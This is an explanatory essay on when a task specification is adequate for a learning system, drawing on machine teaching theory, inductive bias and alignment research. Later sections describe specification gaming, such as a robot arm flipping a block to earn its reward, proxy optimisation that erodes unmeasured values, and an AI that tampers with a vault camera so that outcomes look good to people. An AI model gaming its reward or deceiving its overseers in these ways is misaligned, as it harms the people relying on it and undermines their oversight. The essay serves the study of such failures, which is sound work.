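# When a task specification is good enough for the system that learns from it

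## Tasks, specifications and learners

In machine learning, a specification is everything a person supplies to convey the intended behaviour to a system that learns. It may include examples, judgements that one output is better than another, a scoring rule or a written document. A training procedure searches for a behaviour that fits the specification, instead of the person programming it. The result therefore depends on both the specification and how the procedure searches. Specifications nearly always leave some cases open because there are too many possible cases to cover, and these gaps may or may not cause harm.

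### The basic terms

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as any function that maps inputs to outputs. In a website recommender, the inputs are websites and the outputs are one user's scores for them, so recommending for Pat and recommending for Avery are two tasks, even if the same software does both. Pat's task covers every website, including those Pat has never visited, but a specification covers far less. In the paper's example, a user who says they enjoy reading about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their own serve, and a handful of articles they liked may not settle whether they would enjoy a satire set at a tennis club.

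The learner is the whole procedure that turns a specification into a trained model. It includes the architecture (the layout of the neural network, whose connections have adjustable numbers called weights), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the initial weights, and the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the order of the examples. Strictly speaking, two training runs that differ only in their seed use different learners.

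Most current systems have already had a great deal of training before they receive a task specification. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually begin with pretraining, in which they expose a model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months to give it a broad base of information. They then fine-tune the model on much narrower material, such as radiological images, to improve its performance in that domain. Some of this later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Pretraining counts here as part of the learner, because nobody assembled the pretraining data to convey what one particular person wants. The specification comes afterwards, as fine-tuning data, rewards, or a prompt, which is an instruction given to the finished model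 when it is used.

A situation is out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from those in the training data. For example, a photograph taken at night is out-of-distribution for a bird classifier trained only on daylight photographs. Developers commonly check a model on examples they held back from training, but if those examples came from the same source as the training data, they contain no night photographs either.

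### Why examples leave a choice to the learner

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the simplest form of the argument. With n possible inputs and k possible outputs, there are k^n functions that assign one output to each input. If the person reveals the correct output for m of the inputs, each of the other n − m can still take any of k values, so k^(n−m) functions agree with every example. For any input outside the examples, each possible output is consistent with exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions. The examples therefore give no information about the correct output for a new input, even though they rule out a vast number of functions.

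In their example, the inputs and outputs are both the numbers 0 to 18, and the person reveals that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these three examples, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible outputs for 0, about 15 quintillion for each. Almost anyone would say that 0 goes to 0, using the rule f(x) = x. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the examples just as well because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, but it sends 0 to 9.

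The second rule could be faulted for being more complicated, or for coming from a larger family of rules, in which case its fit to the examples would be weaker evidence. Ebtekar and colleagues answer the second objection by putting each rule in a family of 361 members, with straight lines for the first rule and cubics that begin x³ − 4x² for the second. The cubic family looks rigged, and it is, because they built it from the answer. But nothing in the three examples counts against it, so the sense that it is rigged comes from the reader rather than the examples.

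In machine learning, what the reader brings is called an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the specification equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. A learner without an inductive bias cannot generalise. It also cannot acquire its first bias from experience, because past problems are only more examples. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument with each whole problem as a single input, and find that the next problem is as undetermined as the next number in a sequence.

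This count has limited implications for learning in practice, because it gives every function equal weight and nearly all of those functions are patternless lists. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real datasets compress well, while data drawn at random from all the possibilities hardly compress at all. It also finds that neural networks favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, those that a short computer program can produce), and that even untrained GPT models with random weights do so. Learning therefore works in practice because the bias of common learners suits much of the world. That bias may not suit a particular person's intention, because an unintended rule can be just as simple as the intended one. Ebtekar and colleagues also note that simplicity depends on the language in which the description is written, and that any preference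 among functions can be recast as a preference for short descriptions in some language.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a small experiment on how a language model chooses between tasks that fit the same examples. The prompts contained pairs of numbers with an answer for each, such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4. The task could be "give the first number" or "give the even number". On new pairs, the model gave the even number 0% of the time. With unambiguous examples, which had [3, 4] → 4 in place of [4, 3] → 4, it gave the even number 94% of the time. The model could therefore pick even numbers, but it did not infer that task from the ambiguous examples. A person who wanted the first number would presumably have found nothing wrong with the ambiguous prompt.

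### Underspecification and misspecification

A specification can go wrong in two ways that call for different repairs. Underspecification means that several solutions satisfy the specification but behave differently in deployment. Misspecification means that the specification rewards or shows something the person does not want.

An agent studied in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates underspecification. In a simulated three-dimensional world, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not told, and it earned a reward for each correct visit. During training it was accompanied by an expert bot that always took the correct order, so following the bot worked as well as using the rewards to find the order. At test time the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it, skilfully avoiding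 obstacles but losing reward, even though it could observe the reward. The training rewards were all correct, but no training episode included a partner that took a wrong order. According to Shah and colleagues, which of two such solutions emerges depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights.

(Shah and colleagues call the specification in this case "correct", because by specification they mean the reward function. If the word covers everything the person supplies, the training episodes belong to it too, and those left a gap.)

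An example of misspecification, by contrast, is the neural network for diagnosing skin lesions discussed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged cancerous, so it was an excellent clue in the training images, and it may have carried information that the lesion's appearance did not. The most accurate predictor for those images has to use it. But there would be no ink in deployment, where the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis. A better learner would not help, because it would exploit the ink more thoroughly. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where identically trained models can behave differently in use.

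Comparing how the intended and unintended solutions score on the specification itself tells the two cases apart. The sphere-visiting agent would have scored just as well in training with the intended policy. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse than one that used it. When the solutions tie, the person can add what was missing, which for the agent means some episodes with a bad guide, or hope for a learner with a more suitable bias. When the intended solution scores worse, the person has to correct or remove something already in the specification.

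The literature uses these terms less consistently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes misspecified goals as often due to under-specification, and adds that a system with an imperfectly specified goal can also generalise badly from it. Bengio and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data but carries it over wrongly to new data, as the sphere-visiting agent did. "Task ambiguity", in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), is a form of underspecification in which the examples do not single out the task the user had in mind.

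### The claim under examination

If a finite set of examples cannot settle the cases outside it, then every learning system that works already relies on its learner to fill the gaps. The claim under examination is that people can rely on this deliberately, because a specification need not be complete if the learner fills the gaps acceptably. On this view, the person can ignore most of the 288 quintillion candidates and consider only the unintended solutions that this learner would actually find. Unintended solutions are behaviours that satisfy the specification but not the person's intention.

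People who write prompts for a living tend to start with a short instruction, look at the output, and add a line when something annoys them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected twenty plausible requirements for each of three jobs (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated ten of the twenty for a job, and checked the outputs against both the stated and unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, the share was 70.7%.

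That is decent support for the claim. A further point in its favour is that a longer specification is not always better. Yang and colleagues found that performance on stated requirements could drop by 19% as prompts included more of them.

In the same experiment, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. The models guessed unstated conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about the weather, in only 22.9% of cases, and a developer glancing at a few outputs is likely to overlook such requirements. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as those for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed more, so newer models may well beat the 41.1% average. But developers still couldn't tell from a higher average which of their own unstated requirements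 the model would miss.

### A running example: faithful summaries

In a hypothetical case, a person wants a system that writes faithful summaries, which assert only what the original text supports. They specify this through preference comparisons, judging which of two outputs is better. They read 1,000 pairs, each with one faithful and one unfaithful summary, and always choose the faithful one. The faithful summary is shorter in 950 pairs and longer in the other 50, where faithfulness and brevity conflict.

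| Pairs | Number | The person chooses | "Prefer faithful" | "Prefer short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary is shorter | 950 | the faithful one | agrees | agrees |
| Faithful summary is longer | 50 | the faithful one | agrees | disagrees |

Two rules could explain these choices. "Prefer faithful" matches all 1,000, while "prefer short" matches 950 (95%) even though it isn't based on anything the person cares about.

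The fifty conflicts are evidence against "prefer short", and a learner that must fit every comparison cannot end up with exactly that rule. But it can still learn "prefer short, except in these fifty pairs", which matches all 1,000 choices and behaves exactly like "prefer short" on any later text. A learner that tolerates some error, on the reasonable assumption that human judges make mistakes, might learn plain "prefer short" and treat the fifty conflicts as noise. The counting argument also applies here. Because each pair has two possible verdicts, half of all the functions that agree with the person's 1,000 choices would pick the unfaithful summary on any given new pair. The effect of the comparisons therefore depends on which of these functions the learner tends to reach.

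The same proportions appear in Waterbirds, an image dataset that *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses to study this kind of ambiguity. Its images show landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training images 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, but in the test images only half do, so a classifier that relies on the background becomes less accurate. The summarising system could face the same shift if it moved from news stories to contracts, where a faithful summary has to include the exceptions and so is often the longer one. If the two features conflict in half of the new pairs, "prefer short" drops from 95% agreement with the person to 50%, while "prefer faithful" stays at 100%.

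The comparisons would misspecify the task if the person had been in a hurry and had chosen the shorter summary in all fifty conflicts. "Prefer short" would then match all 1,000 choices and "prefer faithful" only 950. A learner that fitted those comparisons better would write less faithful summaries.

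## What makes a specification adequate for a particular learner

Whether the person's 1,000 comparisons are enough depends on which rule the learner would arrive at, out of all those that fit the comparisons. Machine teaching, a branch of learning theory, describes this dependence exactly. In its standard problem, a teacher who knows the target behaviour and the learning procedure looks for the smallest training set that leads the procedure to the target. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) compares the teacher to the sender of a coded message, with the learning algorithm as a fixed decoder. Someone who writes a specification for a real model is in the sender's position, but usually knows much less about the decoder.

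### Teaching sets with and without a preference

The theory is simplest for yes-or-no tasks. A concept is the set of items for which the correct answer is yes, and a labelled example gives the answer for one item. In the classical model, a teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other under consideration. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10, where every number at or above the threshold gets a yes. A no for 8 and a yes for 9 are enough to teach the threshold 9, because no other whole-number threshold fits both examples.

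In classical teaching, the examples rule out every hypothesis except the correct one, so any learner that fits the examples will succeed. Goldman and Mathias objected to this in 1996 because a teacher who must make every such learner succeed gains nothing from knowing which learner they have.

*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) adds a preference order over the concepts, and the teacher knows this order. When several concepts fit the examples, the learner outputs the one that ranks highest. The examples must therefore exclude the concepts that rank above the target and any that the order leaves unranked against it. Concepts below the target can stay, because the learner will not output them while the target still fits. A teaching set for a target under a given order is thus a classical teaching set for that target once every concept ranked below it is deleted. "Preference"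 here means only this order of selection, which is an explicit inductive bias.

Suppose a mail filter handles 100 senders, and the person wants it to block nobody or exactly one sender. There are then 101 concepts, one for blocking nobody and one for blocking each sender. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) gives the classical answer for any number of items, and the other two rows of the table follow from Gao and colleagues' definition.

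| Learner | Examples needed to teach "block nobody" | Examples needed to teach "block sender 37" |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (classical model) | 100 | 1 |
| Ranks "nobody" above every single sender | 0 | 1 |
| Ranks every single sender above "nobody" | 100 | 1 |

Suppose a filter can block either one of 100 senders or nobody, and a person wants it to block nobody. Classically, the person must give a "let through" example for every sender, because after 99 of them "block the last one" still fits. If the learner ranks "nobody" first, it outputs the right filter with no examples. If it ranks single senders first, the person again needs all 100 examples, and stopping at 99 produces a filter that blocks the sender they left out. A person who wrongly assumes that the learner ranks "nobody" first, and so gives no examples, would get a filter that blocks somebody.

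Knowing the order may therefore not reduce the number of examples a concept needs, but Gao and colleagues prove that adding preferences to an order can't increase it. Their main measure, the preference-based teaching dimension, is more optimistic because it assumes that teacher and learner use whichever order requires the fewest examples. Someone specifying a task for an existing model has to work with the order the model already has.

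A learner's order of preference can't make every concept easy to teach. Different concepts need different teaching sets, so at most one concept can be taught with no examples. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) shows that the average amount of teaching needed can stay small even for the set of everything a computer can compute, provided that the concepts people want to teach tend to be the ones the learner prefers. In the paper's everyday example, someone who hears that "dollars", "euros" and "yens" are examples of a concept and "deutschemarks" is not will usually understand that the concept is currencies that are legal tender today. "Everything except deutschemarks" also fits these four words, but it ranks so low for both speaker and listener that nobody thinks to exclude it. This shared ranking helps less when the speaker means something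 unusual.

The difference between the two models becomes extreme when thresholds can be any real number. Another threshold always fits between the highest example labeled no and the lowest labeled yes, so no finite set of examples is a classical teaching set. But Liu and Zhu point out that two examples are enough for a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The teacher puts one example just below the target and the other the same distance above it. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case with intervals that run from 0 to some endpoint. If the learner ranks shorter intervals higher, a single example labeled yes at the endpoint is enough to teach the interval.

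Suppose both learners receive a yes at 0.4 and a no at 0.6. The support vector machine puts its boundary at 0.5, and the interval learner puts its boundary at 0.4. If the person wanted 0.5, these two examples are adequate for the support vector machine but not for the interval learner, even though they leave the same cases open for both.

### From ranks to odds

A fixed order suits a learner that always reaches the same solution. Training usually involves chance, so it is more realistic to give each solution a probability. Hernández-Orallo and Telle give every concept a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. After some examples, the probability of a concept that still fits is its weight divided by the total weight of all the concepts that still fit. If a learner samples among the fitting concepts in proportion to their weights, this is also the chance that training ends at that concept.

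As an example, we can assign invented weights to the rules in the summarising task. The intended rule, "prefer faithful", has a weight of 0.05. Shortcut A, "prefer short", has 0.60, and shortcut B, "prefer the summary that copies more of the source's phrases", has 0.30. The remaining 0.05 is spread across other bad rules, such as "prefer short, except in these fifty pairs".

| The specification excludes | Weight left | Chance that a sampling learner reaches the intended rule | Output of a learner that takes the highest weight |
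|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.00 | 5% | shortcut A |
| A | 0.40 | 12.5% | shortcut B |
| A and B | 0.10 | 50% | intended rule |
| A, B and about 95% of the tail | 0.0526 | 95% | intended rule |

Excluding A removes more than half of the total weight, but the intended rule's share rises only to 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%, because B is still six times as heavy as the intended rule. Excluding B as well raises the share to 0.05/0.10, or 50%. To reach 95%, the weight t that remains in the tail must satisfy 0.05/(0.05 + t) = 0.95, so t ≈ 0.0026. To reach 99%, t would need to be about 0.0005.

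The heavy shortcuts should be removed first, and they may well be easy to think of. Starting with the tail, and somehow removing every rule in it, would only raise the chance of success from 5% to 5.3%. But even after the heavy shortcuts are removed, the sampling learner still goes wrong half the time, through rules that each have very little weight and that the person may never have imagined.

A much weaker specification is adequate for a learner that always takes the highest-weighted solution. It needs to exclude only A and B, as long as each rule in the tail weighs less than the intended one. With a tail of 0.05, that condition could fail only if the whole tail were a single rule, which would then tie with the intended one. The tail's total weight doesn't matter. Suppose A and B weighed less and the tail contained a thousand rules of 0.0005 each, for a total of 0.5. With A and B excluded,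 this learner would still output the intended rule every time, while the sampling learner would output it about one time in eleven (0.05/0.55).

The person writing a specification therefore has to know both which solutions a learner favours and how consistently it picks the favourite. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and Telle, a concept with a prior weight of 0.05 becomes the most probable after two examples, with a probability just over half. A third example raises that to 71%. The third example is redundant for a learner that always picks the most probable concept, but for a learner that samples, it removes a good part of the remaining risk of picking a wrong one.

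When a learner allows for mistakes in its data, an example that contradicts a rule lowers the rule's weight instead of excluding it. If the learner assumes that 5% of the person's verdicts are wrong, each pair in which faithfulness and brevity conflict multiplies the odds of "prefer faithful" over "prefer short" by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds start at 1 to 12, so two conflicts bring them to about 30 to 1, and fifty conflicts are far more than necessary. A learner would dismiss all fifty as noise only if it had a cruder tolerance for error, such as stopping once it agrees with 95% of the verdicts.

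### The definition

Let P(f | S) be the probability that a given learner, trained on specification S, ends at solution f, and let G be the set of all solutions the person would accept. The specification is adequate for that learner at level p if the probabilities of the solutions in G add up to at least p. The person chooses p according to how bad a failure would be.

For a sampling learner, this becomes a condition on weights:

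weight of the unacceptable solutions that still fit ≤ (1 − p)/p × weight of the acceptable solutions that still fit

The factor is one nineteenth at 95% and one ninety-ninth at 99%. For a learner that always picks the highest-weight solution that still fits, the condition is that this solution belongs to G. Neither condition includes the length of the specification or the number of cases it settles.

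The condition also covers misspecification. Suppose the hurried judge from the earlier example chooses the shorter summary in all fifty conflicts, and the learner must fit every verdict. Then "prefer faithful" no longer fits. If no other acceptable rule fits either, the weight on the right-hand side is zero, and excluding more shortcuts cannot raise it.

Accepting a set of solutions instead of a single target makes a large practical difference. Suppose that 0.04 of the tail in the example belongs to rules the person would be happy with, such as "prefer faithful, and if both are faithful, prefer the clearer one", which leaves only 0.01 bad. Once A and B are gone, the sampling learner reaches an acceptable solution 90% of the time instead of 50%, and to get to 95% the person has to cut the bad part from 0.01 to about 0.0047. The weights of many small acceptable rules add up for a sampling learner,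 but not for a learner that takes the top solution, because only the heaviest rule counts for it.

Liu and Zhu give an exact result of the same kind. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and multiplying all its weights by the same positive number leaves its decisions unchanged. Teaching exact weights to a support vector machine whose boundary runs through the origin takes λ‖θ‖² examples, rounded up, where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. If that product is 10, teaching the exact weights takes ten examples, while teaching the boundary takes one. The nine extra examples are useful only to someone who cares about the exact weights, and very few people do.

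Whether a specification is good enough can also depend on the teacher's effort. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) minimises the sum of the learner's expected loss and the effort of teaching, and in one of its examples the best choice is not to teach at all. An empty specification is good enough in that case because improving it would add more effort than it would save in expected loss.

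### When correct examples do harm

It is tempting to assume that more correct examples can only help. For a learner with a fixed order of preference this is true, since further examples that fit the target exclude some of its rivals and never the target itself. It also holds for a sampling learner with a single target, whose weight stays the same while the total shrinks. (With a set of acceptable solutions it can fail, if the new examples exclude mostly acceptable ones.)

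Teaching theorists often require in their models that a learner that has arrived at the right concept keep it when it receives more examples that fit. This rule is meant to prevent collusion, in which the teacher and learner agree on a secret code. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe one such trick, in which the two number the items and the concepts beforehand and the teacher conveys the fifth concept by showing the fifth item.

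Simon and Telle (2023), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, study a natural learner that breaks the rule. The learner treats the examples as a random sample. For each concept, it multiplies the concept's prior weight by the probability of drawing these examples if that concept were the target. It returns the concept with the highest product, or no answer if there is a tie.

Such a learner can abandon the right answer because of correct evidence. Suppose "faithful" has a prior weight of 0.8 and "faithful and short" has 0.1, with the rest on rules that do not fit. Half of all faithful summaries are short, but all the ones the person writes as demonstrations happen to be short. After one demonstration, prior times likelihood is 0.4 for "faithful" and 0.1 for "faithful and short". After three they tie at 0.1, and after four the narrower rule leads by 0.1 to 0.05. Every demonstration was a faithful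 summary, but four short ones in a row would be a coincidence under the broader rule, so the learner reasonably favors the narrower one. Simon and Telle argue that this should not count as collusion as long as the learner's probabilities reflect facts about the world.

Adequacy is a property of the whole set of examples. Anyone who adds a batch of correct but one-sided examples to a set that works has created a new specification and has to judge it again.

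### Neural networks have no list of preferences

One objection is that a neural network contains no ranking. None of its millions or billions of adjustable numbers is a weight of 0.60 for "prefer short". The orders and weights might then be part of the theorist's description of the learner and not part of the learner itself.

One reply is to define each solution's weight as how often training produces it, which can be estimated by retraining the network many times on the same data with new random initial parameters. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did this for several small networks and datasets. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each estimate, stopping each run once the network classified every training example correctly. In their main experiment, the networks learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits from 10,000 images.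 The researchers identified each solution by its answers on 100 further images, which allows 2^100 different solutions, or about 10^30. A few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability. In effect, these networks had an extremely steep ranking of solutions, although nobody had specified one.

Mingard and colleagues then compared these frequencies with the probability of getting each solution by drawing a network's weights at random, without any training, and keeping only the draws that fit all the training examples. Sampling this way would take far too long, so they approximated these probabilities mathematically. For the most common solutions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, a small difference given that the average solution has a probability of 10^−30. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards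 simple functions* (2018), reported similar agreement for two training algorithms that learned a simple logical function. Networks of this kind therefore behave roughly like the sampling learner in the table, with a prior weight for each solution equal to the share of random networks that compute it.

This second comparison matters more than the first. Any procedure's solutions can be ranked by how often it produces them, but the ranking is useful to someone writing a specification only if it still holds after they change the specification. They want to use what they know about the learner now to predict what it will do after they add fifty pairs. Under random sampling the ranking does hold, because a new example only removes solutions and leaves the relative proportions of the rest unchanged. Trained networks resemble random sampling, which is indirect evidence that their rankings hold in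 the same way.

The resemblance is only approximate. Mingard and colleagues found that changing the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each adjustment) shifted the frequencies for one common optimiser, and that changing the layout of an image network made its most accurate common solution more likely. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020) allows for still more complicated learners, whose preference between two hypotheses may depend on which others still fit and on the hypothesis the learner currently has. The dependence on the current hypothesis seems to describe fine-tuning fairly well, since fine-tuning starts from a model that already does something. Classical teaching is the special case in which every hypothesis ranks equally. But even this framework assumes that the teacher knows the learner's preference function.

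A more serious limitation here is that Mingard and colleagues told solutions apart only by their answers on 100 test images from the same source as the training images. Two rules that agree on those images count as one solution, even if they would disagree in deployment. Estimating the weight of a shortcut requires inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives an example using sequences of brackets. The training data fit two rules, one requiring the brackets to nest properly and the other requiring only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test sequences have equal numbers but do not nest, as in ")(". A model that rejects them all has learned the nesting rule, and one that accepts them all has learned the counting rule. Retraining the model many times and counting the outcomes gives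 an estimate of how likely each rule is. The outcomes can differ even when only the random seed changes.

Training a system repeatedly reveals likely shortcuts far more easily than unlikely ones. A solution with a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in each run will most likely not appear in 10,000 runs. Few people could retrain a large language model even ten times, so for current systems these probabilities are rough guesses, useful mostly for reasoning about the learner, whereas in small experiments they can be measured.

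Theory offers some help with the guesses. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) traces the steep weights to the familiar bias towards simple functions. A great many settings of a network compute the same simple function, while complex functions, intended or not, get exponentially smaller shares of the settings. The paper also criticises the popular idea that solutions which generalise well take up most of the space, because how well a solution generalises depends on the later test cases as well as the training data. Ebtekar and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown whether networks favour everything that a short program can compute, or how far such a bias in the space of possible weights survives practical training methods.

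Underestimating the weight a learner gives a shortcut can ruin the result, while overestimating it leads to some unnecessary examples. Suppose the person in the summarising example has excluded A and the entire tail, and believes that B weighs only 0.002. They would expect the intended rule 96% of the time and might reasonably stop adding examples. If B actually weighs 0.30, they will get the intended rule only 14% of the time. Which facts about the learner deserve the most care depends on how it learns. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) found that a good estimate of the learning rate, which governs how far each example moves the learner, mattered much more than a good estimate of what the learner knew at the start.

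## Whether a specification should hold up under any learner

If a wrong guess about the learner can ruin the result, a specification that needs no guess would be safer. Under the learner-independent standard, every solution that satisfies the specification must be acceptable, so it doesn't matter which one a learner reaches. A classical teaching set meets this standard for a single concept because no other candidate concept fits its examples.

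Examples alone can't specify an open-ended task well enough to hold up under any learner. However many comparisons the person adds, half of the functions that fit them all still rank the unfaithful summary higher on any unseen pair. The standard makes more sense for a reward function, which scores every outcome, including ones nobody has thought of. A reward function meets the standard if all its highest-scoring outcomes are acceptable, because then even an optimiser of unlimited power could pursue it safely.

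### Better optimisers and missing features

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to handle Lego blocks. Its designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. To close this gap, the designers would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block line up with the blue one, and conditions like these are easy to miss.

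Krakovna and colleagues had collected around sixty cases of this kind, and they expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve. A poor algorithm may end up near the intended solution because it never finds a loophole, but a very good one may find an intricate loophole in a reward that is only slightly wrong. So the same specification could be adequate for today's learner and fail for next year's.

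The Lego arm doesn't quite show this, because turning a block over is easier than stacking it. A weak learner could find that loophole as readily as a strong one. The warning applies when loopholes are harder to find than the intended behaviour and learners get better at finding high reward, whether or not it comes from that behaviour. Both conditions seem plausible for very capable systems, and experiments can test them by strengthening the learner while keeping the reward fixed.

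*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result about rewards that leave out something the person values. In its model, the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A robot changes the world step by step to increase a proxy, a reward that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

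Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

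| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, utility rises with the proxy, because the system starts with very little revenue and engagement. Utility peaks at 20, when the proxy has reached 10. The last 1% increase in the proxy, from 14 to 14.14, lowers utility by almost two units and leaves the person worse off than at the start.

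The loss stops there only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The theorem also covers attributes that can fall much lower. For any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, full optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below that level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem requires utility and resource use to increase continuously with every attribute. The proxy must increase with each attribute it includes and never change. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to have this effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this last condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while the person's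 utility keeps returning to a decent level.

They also note that the result holds whatever algorithm the robot uses. But the model already makes the strong assumption that the robot raises the proxy as high as possible. A robot that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would have left the person at the best available point.

Much of the paper is about how to stop the system in time. It defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the start of the table, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so they are the right pair to include in the proxy. When each attribute reaches five, all four are equally sensitive, and the person should switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps updating the proxy in this way gains utility, as long as the system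 wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the system may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Another solution is a system that holds constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, although they admit that this is hard to build when the list of attributes is long and unknown.

The theorem is a good reason not to give an unlimited optimiser an incomplete reward. It gives little hope of meeting the strict standard, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a complete specification impractical and perhaps impossible. Their remedies restrict the optimiser or keep a person involved. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists their paper among works on limiting optimisation power.

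A reward can also fail under full optimisation because of something it includes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that giving even slight credit for a means to an end can produce severe misalignment. In their example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. An agent that stays at the intermediate step collects a small reward all the time, and its average is higher. This result, too, is about a policy that maximises the faulty reward.

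### Answers that nobody can check

The person may also be unable to tell whether an outcome is good. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would look good only because they tamper with the camera. The prediction model must represent the tampering in some form to forecast the video correctly. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", a component that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

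People can reliably label only the cases they understand, such as videos in which a weaker system makes obvious attempts at tampering. Even if every label is correct, two very different reporters fit the labels. The "direct translator" answers from what the prediction model represents about the diamond. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two disagree only when the tampering would fool a person, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle. Any labelling mistakes would turn this underspecification into misspecification, because the human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and score better than the direct translator.

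The summarising task has the same problem. "Prefer the faithful summary" and "prefer the summary this person would judge faithful" give the same answer on all 1,000 pairs if the person judges them correctly. They might give different answers for a long contract if the person would overlook an exception missing from the summary, and no comparison the person can make unaided will distinguish the two rules.

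Better labels are an obvious remedy. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, so that someone who knows what happened provides the labels. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that draws the best possible conclusions using human concepts. AI assistants could help people understand more, but perhaps not as much as the prediction model learned in training.

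After several such attempts, Christiano and colleagues conclude that they need an inductive bias or a regulariser (an extra penalty that steers training towards some solutions). A penalty on complexity might help, because the human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, but the direct translator could be even more complex if the prediction model's concepts differ enough from human ones. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers depend more on the prediction model's state. A human simulator could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers.

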